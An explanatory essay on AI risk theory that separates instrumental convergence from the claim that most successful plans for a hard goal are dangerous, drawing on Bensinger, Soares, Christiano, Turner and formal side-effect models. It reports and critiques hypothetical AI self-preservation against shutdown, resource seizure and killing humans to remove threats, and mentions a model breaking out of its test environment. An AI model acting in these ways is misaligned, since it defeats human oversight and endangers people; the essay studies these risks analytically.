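# Instrumental convergence and the claim that most plans for reaching a goal are unsafe

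## What does the claim say, and how does it differ from instrumental convergence?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis in artificial intelligence (AI) theory that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because those aims help with almost any goal. The standard statements of the thesis come from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. Writers who expect advanced AI to cause a catastrophe often also rely on a related thesis, that most plans that would achieve a sufficiently hard goal are dangerous. People have often treated these similar-sounding theses as one, but the first is about goals and the second is about plans, and evidence for one may not bear on the other.

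### The Outcome Pump

A goal specifies an outcome but not how to reach it. To illustrate this, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, imagined a device called the Outcome Pump in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). The device contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified event occurs. If the event is a coin landing heads, time resets whenever the coin lands tails, so the only history that survives is one in which it lands heads.

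The user can also give a graded instruction by setting a different chance of a reset for each outcome. With a 99% chance of a reset after heads and a 1% chance after tails, the odds on a fair coin move from 1:1 to 99:1 in favour of tails. In general, the pump multiplies the ordinary probability of an outcome $o$ by the chance that no reset follows it, and then rescales so that everything sums to one:

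$$P_{\text{pump}}(o) \propto P(o) \times (1 - r(o))$$

Here $r(o)$ is the reset probability the user has chosen. The device has no mind and no malice. The stated event happens in whatever way is most likely given the user's settings and the ordinary course of the world.

In Yudkowsky's story, the user is in a wheelchair and the user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump does not take English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the centre. If the user had ruled out futures that scatter the building's materials, the mother would instead have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck. Ruling out one bad route leaves the others open. Yudkowsky concluded that there are "too many possible paths through Time" for anyone to list the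 bad ones beforehand, and that a device of this kind would be safe only if it shared all of the user's standards of judgement.

A *plan* is a sequence of actions that pushes the world towards some state. In the story, sending in a firefighter is one plan for getting the mother out, and detonating the gas main is another. A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A *side effect* is a change that a plan makes to the world beyond its goal. The mother's death is a side effect here because the instruction mentioned only her distance from the building. *Plan space* is the set of all plans that anyone could write down, regardless of how likely each one is. Human rescuers consider only a very small part of plan space, and blowing up the building does not occur to them. Yudkowsky thought this was why "get my mother out of the building" sounds like a much safer wish than it is.

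The example shows that harmful routes exist and that a list of prohibitions will probably miss some of them, but it doesn't show that most routes are harmful. Suppose that the mother's chance of an ordinary rescue is 1 in 10, and that the chance of a gas explosion that throws her clear is 1 in 100,000. If the user asks only that she end up outside, and gives every such outcome the same reset probability, the rescue stays 10,000 times likelier than the explosion. The explosion becomes likelier only if the instruction favors distance steeply enough to overcome that ratio. In a May 2024 note, Yudkowsky pointed out that the device is not an AI and that his subject was how much information it takes to specify what people value.

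### Instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) reasoned from the agent rather than from the possible plans. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example was a chess-playing robot, which he also used in a March 2008 talk that he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The robot can't play chess once somebody switches it off, so if it selects actions for their effect on how much chess it plays, it will act to stay on, although nobody gave it a wish to survive. By the same reasoning, it will try to acquire resources, because space, time, matter and energy are useful for almost any goal.

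Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the instrumental convergence thesis and worded it in the way later writers usually quote. An *instrumental goal* is one that an agent pursues because it helps with something else. Bostrom called an instrumental goal convergent if attaining it would raise the agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals. One of his examples is survival. An agent can usually do more for a future goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own existence.

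Bostrom also gave the everyday example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone values this for its own sake, but people with very different goals do it because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of most of those goals. He used the example to explain why he disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge that people don't feel when they file taxes.

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, sets a stricter standard than usefulness. A type of strategy is convergent only if, for most goals, the best strategy the agent can find belongs to that type. For example, if you want to be in San Francisco, paying someone $20,000 for a plane ticket is better than staying at home, but somebody else sells the ticket for $400. Buying the $20,000 ticket is therefore useful for a great many goals but the best choice for hardly any. The entry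 defines "most" as 90%, an admittedly arbitrary figure, of a large set of goals that short computer programs can express.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats a subgoal as convergent, roughly, if a rational agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue it. His wording differs from Arbital's, but he uses much the same method of varying the final goal and seeing what the agent's choices have in common.

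### Counting goals and counting plans

Unlike instrumental convergence, which is about many different goals, this claim is about the different plans for reaching a single goal. The usual example is whole-brain emulation, a working computer copy of a human brain, which nobody knows how to build. The claim is that most of the plans that would produce one are dangerous.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who wrote his doctoral thesis on instrumental convergence, pointed out in January 2026 that this is a separate question, and he called the pessimistic answer to it *success-conditioned convergence*. It is the thesis that most of the plans that achieve a given hard goal involve dangerous behaviour by the AI. Write $p^*(g)$ for the best plan for goal $g$, $X$ for the plans that pursue some subgoal such as gaining resources, and $D$ for the dangerous plans. The two theses are then:

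- Instrumental convergence: for most goals $g$, the plan $p^*(g)$ is in $X$.
- Success-conditioned convergence: for a given hard goal $g$, most of the plans that achieve $g$ are in $D$.

Instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, whereas the claim that plans are unsafe is about most plans for reaching a goal. The claims also attribute different properties to plans, since $X$ is about usefulness and $D$ is about harm. A plan can be in $X$ without being in $D$. For example, Arbital notes that a benevolent agent trying to build a flourishing civilisation would also want more resources.

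Neither thesis implies the other. The table below describes two invented worlds, each with three goals. Exactly four plans work for each goal, and the most reliable is on the left.

| World | Goal | Most reliable plan | Next plan | Next plan | Least reliable plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Eradicate a disease | Seizes the power grid | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| A | Cool a city | Seizes the power grid | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
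| A | Stop a flood | Seizes the power grid | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| B | Eradicate a disease | Vaccinates (harmless) | Kills all carriers | Releases an untested virus | Poisons the water supply |
| B | Cool a city | Plants trees (harmless) | Dims the sun and ruins harvests | Leaks coolant into a river | Cuts power to hospitals |
| B | Stop a flood | Builds a levee (harmless) | Drowns the next valley | Collapses an occupied mine | Buries a village |

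In world A, instrumental convergence is true because the best plan for every goal seizes the power grid. Success-conditioned convergence is false there, since three quarters of the plans that work are harmless. In world B, success-conditioned convergence is true because three quarters of the plans that work for each goal do grave harm. But the harm doesn't come from a shared subgoal, and the best plans for the three goals have no way of gaining power in common, so instrumental convergence is false.

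The worlds are also dangerous in the hands of different systems. An agent that always takes the most reliable plan is a menace in world A and perfectly safe in world B. A system that draws at random among the plans that work is safe three times out of four in world A and harmful three times out of four in world B. (Even this assumes that the draw gives all four plans equal weight, which is a choice and not something that the list of plans settles.)

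### How the two claims came together

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay was about routes to a goal, while Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about the goals themselves. Routes became central to the discussion again after November 2021, when Yudkowsky debated the difficulty of alignment with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raemon (2022) tried to explain what Yudkowsky meant, using a lightly fictionalised version of a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth.

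Wentworth's character imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He claims that most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, and that most of those acquire them in ways unfriendly to human values. He argues that human values take a lot of information to specify, so few plans will happen to respect them. He stresses that he has only listed plans, without describing an agent or a choice. If he is right, the problem would also affect an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. Someone who asked it for 100 cancer plans should not expect half of them to be reasonable.

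A commenter replied that the argument has the same structure if "cure cancer" is replaced with "win a chess game against a grandmaster", yet chess programs win without seizing anything. The commenter listed nine tasks, ending with "take over the galaxy", and accepted the argument for that last one. The argument as stated gives no way to tell where between chess and the galaxy the danger begins, or whether it includes founding a billion-dollar company or curing cancer. Other commenters answered that chess is safe because it is easy and cut off from the physical world, or that a powerful enough optimiser would not be safe even at chess, since it might drug the grandmaster. I think the objection still holds, because success-conditioned convergence is a claim about *hard* goals and needs an account of which goals are hard in the relevant way.

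In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, explicitly joined the two theses. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) He considered a random plan that achieves whole-brain emulation, with plans weighted by length, and wrote that "the instrumental convergence thesis holds for the plans themselves". He counted thoughts and text outputs as actions, so his claim covers systems that only write.

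To infer from instrumental convergence that most plans are unsafe, one must also assume that gathering resources is common among the plans that succeed, not only a feature of the best one, and that the gathering does harm. The two theses are easy to merge because, if resources help with nearly every goal, one would expect plans that succeed at a hard goal to gather them, and doing so on a large scale could well be dangerous. In 2026, Turner separated the theses while arguing that neither holds without assumptions about how an AI system selects its plans.

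### How bad is "dangerous"?

What success-conditioned convergence claims also depends a good deal on the meaning of "dangerous". On the weakest reading, it claims that most successful plans have some bad side effect. This is close to a truism for any large undertaking and need not alarm anyone. Yudkowsky gives the example of a family dog that fetches a fireman and then dies under a car. He thinks the rescue is clearly worth it despite this side effect.

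A stronger reading is that most successful plans do serious harm, more than people would accept in exchange for the goal. Wentworth's "unfriendly to human values" seems close to this reading, though the phrase could cover anything from stolen computing time to a coup. The strongest reading is that most successful plans kill everyone. Bensinger asserts this for whole-brain emulation, "with very high probability", but a few lines later he makes the much weaker claim that successful plans tend to be "dangerous".

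Showing that most plans are unsafe in a weak sense does not show that they are unsafe in a stronger one. Of 1,000 plans that succeed, 990 might have a bad side effect, 100 might do serious harm, and one might cause extinction. The weakest reading requires showing only that goals leave out many things people value and that ambitious plans disturb some of them. Showing that most plans do serious harm also requires an argument about the scale of the damage and about why the plan would not stop short or repair it. Showing that most plans cause extinction further requires a reason why the plan would reach every human population, either because leaving survivors lowers its chance of success or because it makes the planet uninhabitable. For example, a plan that seized a continent's power stations for a year would be a catastrophe, but most of humanity would survive it.

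## What is the strongest case that most successful plans are dangerous?

Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave the fullest statement of the case in April 2023, in a list of ten reasons for expecting advanced AI to end in disaster. He argued that any sequence of actions that pushes the world into a state that is hard enough to reach is dangerous, whoever or whatever comes up with it. He said people often mistakenly attribute the danger of advanced AI to something murky about "agents" or self-awareness.

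### A plan picked at random

In Bensinger's thought experiment, someone picks a plan at random from all those that could be written in a formal language, such as a programming language, with short plans more likely to be picked than long ones. If the plan would fail to produce fast whole-brain emulation, they discard it and pick again. When they get a plan that would work, they press a button that carries it out, without reading the plan first. Bensinger claims that pressing the button would very probably kill all humans.

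The draw needs a rule like the one about length because there are infinitely many writable plans, and they can't all have the same chance. Bensinger gave no formula, but a common choice is to halve a plan's weight for every extra bit it takes to write. If $\ell(\pi)$ is the length of plan $\pi$ in bits, $s(\pi)$ is its chance of success and $D$ is the set of plans that kill everyone, then

$$P(D \mid \text{success}) = \frac{\sum_{\pi \in D} 2^{-\ell(\pi)}\, s(\pi)}{\sum_{\pi} 2^{-\ell(\pi)}\, s(\pi)}$$

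and the claim is that this fraction is close to one.

The claim that most successful plans are dangerous does not assume that anyone wants to cause harm. Bensinger thought it sounds wrong because people wrote nearly all the impressive plans we have seen, and people have very similar values and ways of thinking. The worst plans never occur to them, as with the human rescuers in the Outcome Pump story.

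### Why the plan would kill people

Inventing fast whole-brain emulation usually takes a great deal of new knowledge and technology, which Bensinger argued would be enough to do many other dangerous things. By itself, this argument shows only that whoever carries out the plan *could* do great harm. Similarly, a country with a large civil nuclear industry has much of what it needs to build a bomb but may never build one.

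He therefore added that a plan is likelier to succeed if it also includes steps that gather and control as many resources as possible and eliminate potential threats. In the formula, such steps raise $s(\pi)$. Suppose that two plans are equally long, and that one takes over every computer it can reach and works half the time, while the other rents its computers and works one time in twenty. The draw then returns the first plan ten times as often. (The extra steps also take up space, which lowers a plan's weight, and Bensinger did not estimate the size of either effect.)

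Finally, people are both resources and potential threats. Bostrom had made this point in 2014, and Bensinger extended it to the food, water, air and sunlight that people need. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, also of MIRI, considered an AI that is completely indifferent to humanity. He argued that it would gain by burning the biosphere as long as this yields more energy than it uses, even though the sun holds far more energy than all living things. If the AI also enclosed the sun to capture its light, the Earth would freeze anyway. People would be a threat because a species that has just built one superintelligence could build another, and Soares thought that killing them would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent it.

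In reply to Soares, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, guessed that an AI would gain only between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by about a month. If so, even a tiny preference for keeping people alive would be enough for the AI to spare them. He put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions nearer to 50% than to 99%, and he thought those deaths were more likely to come from other causes, such as wars between AI systems, than from indifference. Soares responded that he had only meant to cover an AI that doesn't care about people at all.

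A randomly drawn plan resembles Soares's case because the draw selects only for brain emulation. But if sparing people barely lowers a plan's chance of success, as Christiano's estimates suggest, then selecting for success can't explain why lethal plans are so common.

The best available reason to expect lethal plans to dominate the draw seems to be that they can be shorter, although Bensinger did not spell this out. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* points out that human values take a lot of information to specify. Pursuing a goal by whatever works takes few bits. If the clauses that keep a plan within human values add 20 bits, they cut its weight by a factor of about a million, far more than the tenfold effect above. But a plan can leave people alive without encoding everything they value, for example by using one laboratory and then stopping.

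### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument is:

1. Plans that succeed at a goal as hard as whole-brain emulation usually involve gaining capabilities great enough to kill everyone.
2. Most of these plans, weighted by length, also gather as many resources as possible and remove potential threats.
3. People and the things they need to live are among the resources, and people are among the threats, so carrying out such a plan kills everyone.
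4. Therefore a random successful plan would very probably kill everyone.
5. Current machine learning is on track to produce systems that are, in the ways that matter, more like random successful plans than like human planners.
6. Somebody will use such a system for a goal this hard, and somebody or something will carry out the plan.
7. Therefore everyone will very probably die.

Bensinger left premise 6 unstated. His reason for premise 2 also doesn't fully support it, because a step can make success more likely without appearing in most successful plans.

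### From random plans to trained systems

Premise 5 connects the thought experiment to real machines. The human planners Bensinger had in mind were a civilisation of people like the mathematician John von Neumann, and he thought developers would build something closer to the random draw well before they could build anything like that. He argued that developers are making powerful general search processes, and search processes that find other search processes. Training searches through the possible settings of a neural network for ones that score well, and the resulting network may itself search through plans, with no human doing the searching at either level.

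Systems that learn by imitating human text were already the obvious counterexample in 2023. Bensinger doubted that they could reach goals like whole-brain emulation at all. If they did, he expected them to be something alien that had become good at prediction, since a system can model humans without being human, just as it can model clouds without being a cloud.

In a footnote, he conceded that neither the random plan nor the human civilisation approximates a machine learning system particularly well. His point was that people trust plans either because the plans are weak or because human brains produced them, and that neither reason will last. But the concession weakens the argument, because a system can be closer to a random draw than to a human planner and still propose harmless plans nearly every time. The "very probably" in step 4 therefore doesn't carry over to step 7.

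One of Bensinger's commenters suggested a version that's easier to defend. Human biology and culture give human plans many peculiar features. The plans of large neural networks will lack these features, so they will differ from ours much more than any two people's plans differ from each other, and instrumental convergence makes that difference dangerous. This version doesn't depend on the networks resembling a random draw, but it does assume that the missing features are the ones that keep human plans safe. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disputed that assumption, pointing out that people's brains also differ without making them enemies, and that training on human data gives networks some human-like habits.

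Bensinger also said that his argument would fail if a system drew from a much narrower set of plans that were still powerful enough for the task but far less dangerous. He doubted that anyone knew how to build such a system, because doing novel science would take it into situations unlike those in its training.

### Plans that an AI only recommends

If the danger lies in the actions, it matters little who performs them. In a reply to a commenter, Bensinger compared the usual picture of AI risk to a lion that is safe as long as it stays in its cage. On that picture, a program that only writes text is harmless. But if people carry out a lethal sequence of actions that no human devised, they die just as they would if the program had carried it out. Having the program recommend plans instead of executing them therefore does not remove the problem.

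An optimistic researcher might answer that people can read the plans first and reject the bad ones. Raemon's character in the 2022 dialogue objects that the researcher may not be able to tell which plans are harmful, and that if good plans are very rare, the researcher will have to read an enormous number of bad ones before finding a good one. He also worries that training the system to produce only reasonable-seeming plans might yield plans that merely look reasonable.

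*Tools want to become agents* describes a more specific way for advice to go wrong. Someone who consults an advisory AI controls an unusually powerful resource, the AI itself. For almost any goal, the best plan available is therefore to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This step may not be explicit in the plan. The plan might be a complicated project that has this result as a side effect, or it might lead people to consult the AI so often that it ends up in control.

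Another of Bensinger's commenters said he had left out how science is done. People have carried out many plans, and when physicists built the atomic bomb they first checked that it would not ignite the atmosphere. The commenter expected a mixed team of humans and slightly superhuman AIs that kept the usual reviews to be about as safe as the rest of science. The commenter agreed that "pushbutton science", in which one system plans the research and an automated laboratory runs it unreviewed, could be dangerous, but attributed the danger to the missing checks. This reassurance depends on whether reviewers can understand the plans, and they may not if the goal is well beyond human science.

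### Plans or agents?

Zack M. Davis made the boldest claim that the danger lies in plans themselves. In a group discussion that Turner (2026) quotes at the start of *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Davis called instrumental convergence "a fact about reality (about the space of possible plans), not AI psychology". Turner rejected this because he thinks any such claim assumes something about how an AI system selects its plans.

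A commenter defended Davis's side with an analogy. An open door connects two equal containers of gas. Anyone who shuts it will fail to trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because hardly any of the possible arrangements are that uneven. (With only 10,000 particles, 55% is already ten standard deviations from an even split.) A device that tracked every particle and moved the door fast enough could trap more, so the result does depend on how the door closes. But for any ordinary door, counting the arrangements explains the result well. Similarly, most programs that produce a brain emulator might also kill humanity, and this might be roughly why a real attempt goes wrong, even though a safer way to select a program is possible in principle.

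The commenter left open whether AI is like the gas. One difference is that nobody sorts the particles in an ordinary container, whereas developers train their systems towards outputs that people approve of. That makes a developer at least a little like the particle-tracking device.

Richard Ngo, replying to an earlier version of Bensinger's list on Twitter, called it a terrible framing for the basics. Ngo worried about agents that try to achieve goals, and Bensinger seemed to be calling that worry a misconception. Ngo had also once tried to teach beginners all the nuances of his thinking about agency, and it had gone badly. One of Bensinger's commenters agreed that the list needed testing on newcomers but defended its emphasis. People commonly think convergence is a property of agents when it is a property of problems, and the commenter thought an introduction should start by correcting a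 mistake with so many consequences. Bensinger added that he had written the list to summarise his own reasons, not to make the most persuasive case.

Beneath the disagreement about teaching is a substantive one that goes back to the 2021 debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Ngo, who wrote the list of nine tasks that runs from chess to taking over the galaxy, explained in the same 2022 discussion that by agency he meant something close to a comparative advantage at tasks like taking over the world. Evolution shaped humans heavily for that kind of task and hardly at all for mathematics, so he expected that machines could beat people at many intellectual tasks while being much less agentic. He accepted that a sufficiently general system could take over anyway, but he doubted that the *first* systems able to do some decisive piece of science would already be like that. He thought Yudkowsky disagreed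 because Yudkowsky considered intelligence and agency to be very strongly linked.

Yudkowsky and Soares return the focus to the agent in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the online *Resources for Chapter 3*, they argue that building AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them "want" things, meaning only that the AIs reliably steer the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares argues that the more a system's success depends on making and revising long-term plans, the more consistently it will push things into specific states. He calls this connection almost tautological. If he is right, it makes little difference whether the argument is framed around plans or agents. A fixed list of steps won't produce a brain emulator,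 and anything that keeps finding new steps when the old ones fail is behaving like an agent. But this depends on the link between hard tasks and agency that Ngo questions.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning in the supplement's *Aren't AIs just tools?*. They argue that engineers can't make AIs docile by wishing for it, because training for effectiveness also tends to make AIs more driven. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. *Resources for Chapter 5* rests the case for extinction on two central points, that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount. Replying to Christiano requires the second point, but that point is a claim about an AI's preferences, and Bensinger's random draw was meant to show the danger without any such claim.

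### Where the objections strike

Ngo's list of tasks challenges premise 1, because it leaves open whether any goal worth asking for is hard enough to need dangerous capabilities. One objection to premise 2, that most successful plans gather resources and remove threats, is that "most" depends on how plans are weighted. Another is that the premise is circular, since the shortest successful plan may be to build a powerful AI and do what it recommends. Bensinger answered that this only adds a step to the story. Christiano's estimates count against premise 3, the move from gathering resources to killing everyone. The appeal to scientific review concerns premise 6, that somebody will carry out the plan. Pope's reply targets the bridge in premise 5. If it succeeds, everything up to step 4 could still be true, and nearly all successful plans might be lethal even though trained systems hardly ever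 propose one.

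## Why would reaching a goal damage things the goal does not mention?

Bensinger argues that successful plans kill people because they involve gathering resources and removing threats. A plan can also do damage without gaining any power, because its goal covers only a few of the things people value. If this happens often enough, most successful plans could be unsafe even if hardly any involve seeking power.

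### What the goal leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The reward depends only on the box, so the robot will probably knock the vase over if that is the quickest way. As with the Outcome Pump, adding a penalty for breaking the vase would not prevent other accidents, such as a short-circuited socket or a damaged wall.

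Suppose the world has $n$ features and the goal scores only $k$ of them. Two plans that produce the same values for those $k$ features get the same score, whatever they do to the other $n-k$. Amodei and colleagues compared this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI in which a formal description of an action has to state everything the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes.

Leaving something out of a goal doesn't by itself make damage to it likely. If walking round the vase takes no longer than walking through it, the reward favours neither route. Damage then needs another cause, which is sometimes just ignorance. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and carried on cleaning, smearing them around the house. The smearing did nothing to further the robot's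 goal. The same paper points out that such side effects can occur even when a system's objective matches what its user wants, so they don't prove that the goal was badly chosen.

### Trading away what the goal leaves out

An agent is much more likely to cause damage when the damage helps it reach its goal. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent might cause major disruption if doing so gave it "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand". The computer scientist Stuart Russell had made a more general claim in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that if an objective depends on only some of the variables in a system, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. Russell listed the tendency to acquire resources as a separate point in the fuller passage, which the research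 group AI Impacts reproduces on its wiki, so his claim about unconstrained variables does not depend on it.

Variables that the objective doesn't mention become extreme because the optimiser compares plans only by the variables it does mention. If giving up some of an unmentioned variable produces even a little more of a mentioned one, the optimiser ranks that plan higher, and it continues the exchange until there is nothing left to give up.

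*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically. A person values $L$ attributes of the world and prefers more of each. A robot receives a *proxy*, an objective that stands in for what the person wants but mentions only some of the $L$ attributes. Each attribute has a minimum, and all of them share limited resources, so once the limit is reached, raising one attribute requires lowering another. The robot then maximizes the proxy.

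Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers can't easily measure the last two, so the proxy includes only revenue and quality. The table gives illustrative values, with a minimum of zero for each attribute and a starting point high in diversity and well-being.

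| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point for people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the optimisation helps, because revenue and quality are scarce and can be raised with little loss elsewhere. Near the start, raising revenue by one unit lowers diversity by only about a seventh of a unit. By the third row, it lowers diversity by about seven units. In the last step, the system removes all the remaining diversity and well-being, worth 2 points to people, to gain 0.14 on the proxy.

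Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy, so the state would not have been the best one. In the table, people lose less than 2 points compared with the start, so this result alone doesn't imply a disaster.

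Their main theorem says when the loss is much larger. Write $U(s)$ for the person's utility in state $s$ and $C(s) \leq 0$ for the resource limit. The condition is that, for every level $u$, the set

$$\{s : C(s) \leq 0 \text{ and } U(s) \geq u\}$$

is compact, which means roughly that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under that condition, and for any level of utility however low, full optimisation of an incomplete proxy ends at or below that level, provided that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The result holds whatever algorithm the robot uses.

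The model assumes much of what makes the theorem's result so bleak. All attributes draw on the same limited resources, so the robot can always gain by sacrificing the ones that the proxy omits. But a vase in a corner that the robot never visits doesn't use any resources the robot needs. The model also assumes that the robot pursues one fixed objective as far as it can. In the same model, people gain if the robot holds the unmentioned attributes constant, and they can also gain from updating the objective often enough, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources.

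In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) found that a proxy can be catastrophic even if it covers every attribute in a simplified way. They were addressing an objection by Neth, who argued that realistic proxies might be of this kind. In one of their models, training guarantees only that the agent's values match people's in all but a given share of possible states. If people consider no state perfect, one mismatched state is enough to allow a catastrophe.

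For example, two switches at a railway junction give four possible states. People assign a value of 0.9 to the state where both trains go straight and 0 to the state where both turn and crash. An agent that assigns the same values as people to the other three states but assigns 1 to the crash will cause the crash once it is powerful enough.

This shows that a catastrophic proxy can pass the test, but not that most proxies that pass are catastrophic. Suppose training gets exactly one of the four states wrong, chosen at random, and gives it a random value between 0 and 1. The error is catastrophic only if the wrong state is the crash and its value exceeds 0.9, which happens 2.5% of the time. Real errors need not be random, but we can't infer much about how common bad cases are from the existence of one.

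### The world already suits people

Even changes that bring the optimiser no advantage may tend to be harmful. Amodei and colleagues argued that because the environment is already fairly good by human standards, a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) developed this into a way for a robot to learn what people want. In its example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room, yet the vase is intact. If she didn't care about vases, she might well have broken it by now, so the robot can infer that she does care.

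Their algorithm calculates how likely each set of values Alice might hold would be to produce the room as the robot finds it, and favours the values that explain the room best. In small simulated worlds, a robot using the algorithm avoided the vase and learned to harvest apples after seeing some already in a basket. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later extended the idea to simulated robot control, where the program reproduced a particular skill from a single state.

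Two of the tests by Shah and colleagues show why "change is bad" is too simple a rule. In one, a toy train needs a fresh battery to keep running. When the instruction mentioned only the door, methods that penalised all change counted using up the battery as damage and let the train stop. The new algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and delivered the battery. In the other test, the vase was nowhere near Alice's shortest route, so finding it intact gave no evidence about her wishes, and the robot broke it.

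Shah and colleagues also note that people want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, although human action didn't put it there. The present state of the world can therefore suit people in ways they didn't cause. But it also includes disease and poverty, which almost everyone would like to change.

How far a feature moves matters a great deal. Suppose that a room is at 19 degrees, its occupants would prefer 21, and their discomfort grows with the square of the distance from 21. A random change of one degree is as likely to help as to hurt. A change of ten degrees makes things worse in either direction. If $d$ is the size of the change and both directions are equally likely, the average increase in discomfort is

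$$\frac{(2+d)^2 + (2-d)^2}{2} - 2^2 = d^2$$

so a change ten times larger does a hundred times the damage on average. Something similar should be true of any feature that is already close to where people want it. Small random changes are then nearly harmless and large ones are nearly always bad.

### Five hundred features

These mechanisms seem more threatening when there are many features to damage. Suppose that people value 500 features of the world and that a plan leaves each one intact with probability 0.99. If the features are independent, the chance that it leaves all of them intact is

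$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$$

or about 0.7%. More than 99% of plans damage something, although any given feature is almost certainly safe. On average, a plan damages five.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that each feature survives with probability 0.99. If the probability is 0.999, about 61% of plans leave every feature intact, and if it is 0.9999, about 95% do. Nobody has measured this probability for real plans.

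The assumption that features are damaged independently matters just as much. Suppose 95% of plans stay inside a laboratory and damage nothing, while 5% have effects that spread outside it, damaging each feature with probability 0.2. Each feature still survives with probability 0.99, and the average plan still damages five features, but the harmful 5% now damage about 100 features each. Correlation makes harmful plans rarer but much worse in this example. Damage to real features is surely correlated, since a flood that destroys a house also destroys its furniture.

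Most side effects are also trivial. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) contrasts an AI coding agent that misspells the name of a command with one that deletes a production database. Both are errors, but a count that treats them equally is of little use in judging how dangerous an agent is. Suppose, then, that one damaged feature in 100 amounts to serious harm. Keeping the 500 independent features and varying the chance of damaging each one gives:

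| Chance of damaging each feature | Plans that leave all 500 intact | Plans that do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 95% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 10% | Almost none | 39% |
| 50% | Almost none | 92% |

In the third row, nearly every plan damages something, but only one in twenty does serious harm. Most plans do serious harm only when the chance of damaging each feature is above about 14%. The one-in-100 figure is invented and probably shouldn't stay fixed, because a plan that moves features further will do more serious damage to the ones it affects. The last two rows may therefore understate the harm.

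### From buying milk to harder goals

Buying milk probably belongs above the top row. It takes half an hour, affects a few people and ends when the milk is in the fridge. The shopper also uses roads, pays prices and obeys laws that other people developed partly to stop such errands from harming anyone.

Russell's claim is also least certain for goals this modest. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers an AI that can make 10 widgets with conventional methods, 15 with efficient ones and 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry. The AI benefits from taking over the world if it has to make as many widgets as possible, but if it only has to make 15, it could apparently do its job and leave everything else roughly as it is.

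The post then argues that even this may be unsafe. Suppose the AI's score is $-(v-15)^2$, where $v$ is the number of widgets. Its expected score is

$$-\text{Var}(v) - (\mathbb{E}[v] - 15)^2$$

so it loses points for an average other than 15 and also for any variation around it. An AI that already averages 15 can still improve its score by making production more predictable, for instance by taking control of its supply chains. This route to harm goes through gaining control, though, so it belongs with the arguments about power.

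In the recommendation example, a sufficiently hard goal rules out every harmless plan, even without power-seeking. The system can reach a proxy score of 10 with the best outcome for people, a true utility of 20, though it could also reach 10 while letting diversity and well-being fall to zero. To reach 14, it must use at least 98 of the 100 units in the resource limit on revenue and quality. Diversity and well-being can then add up to no more than 2, so true utility cannot exceed 16, whoever chooses the plan.

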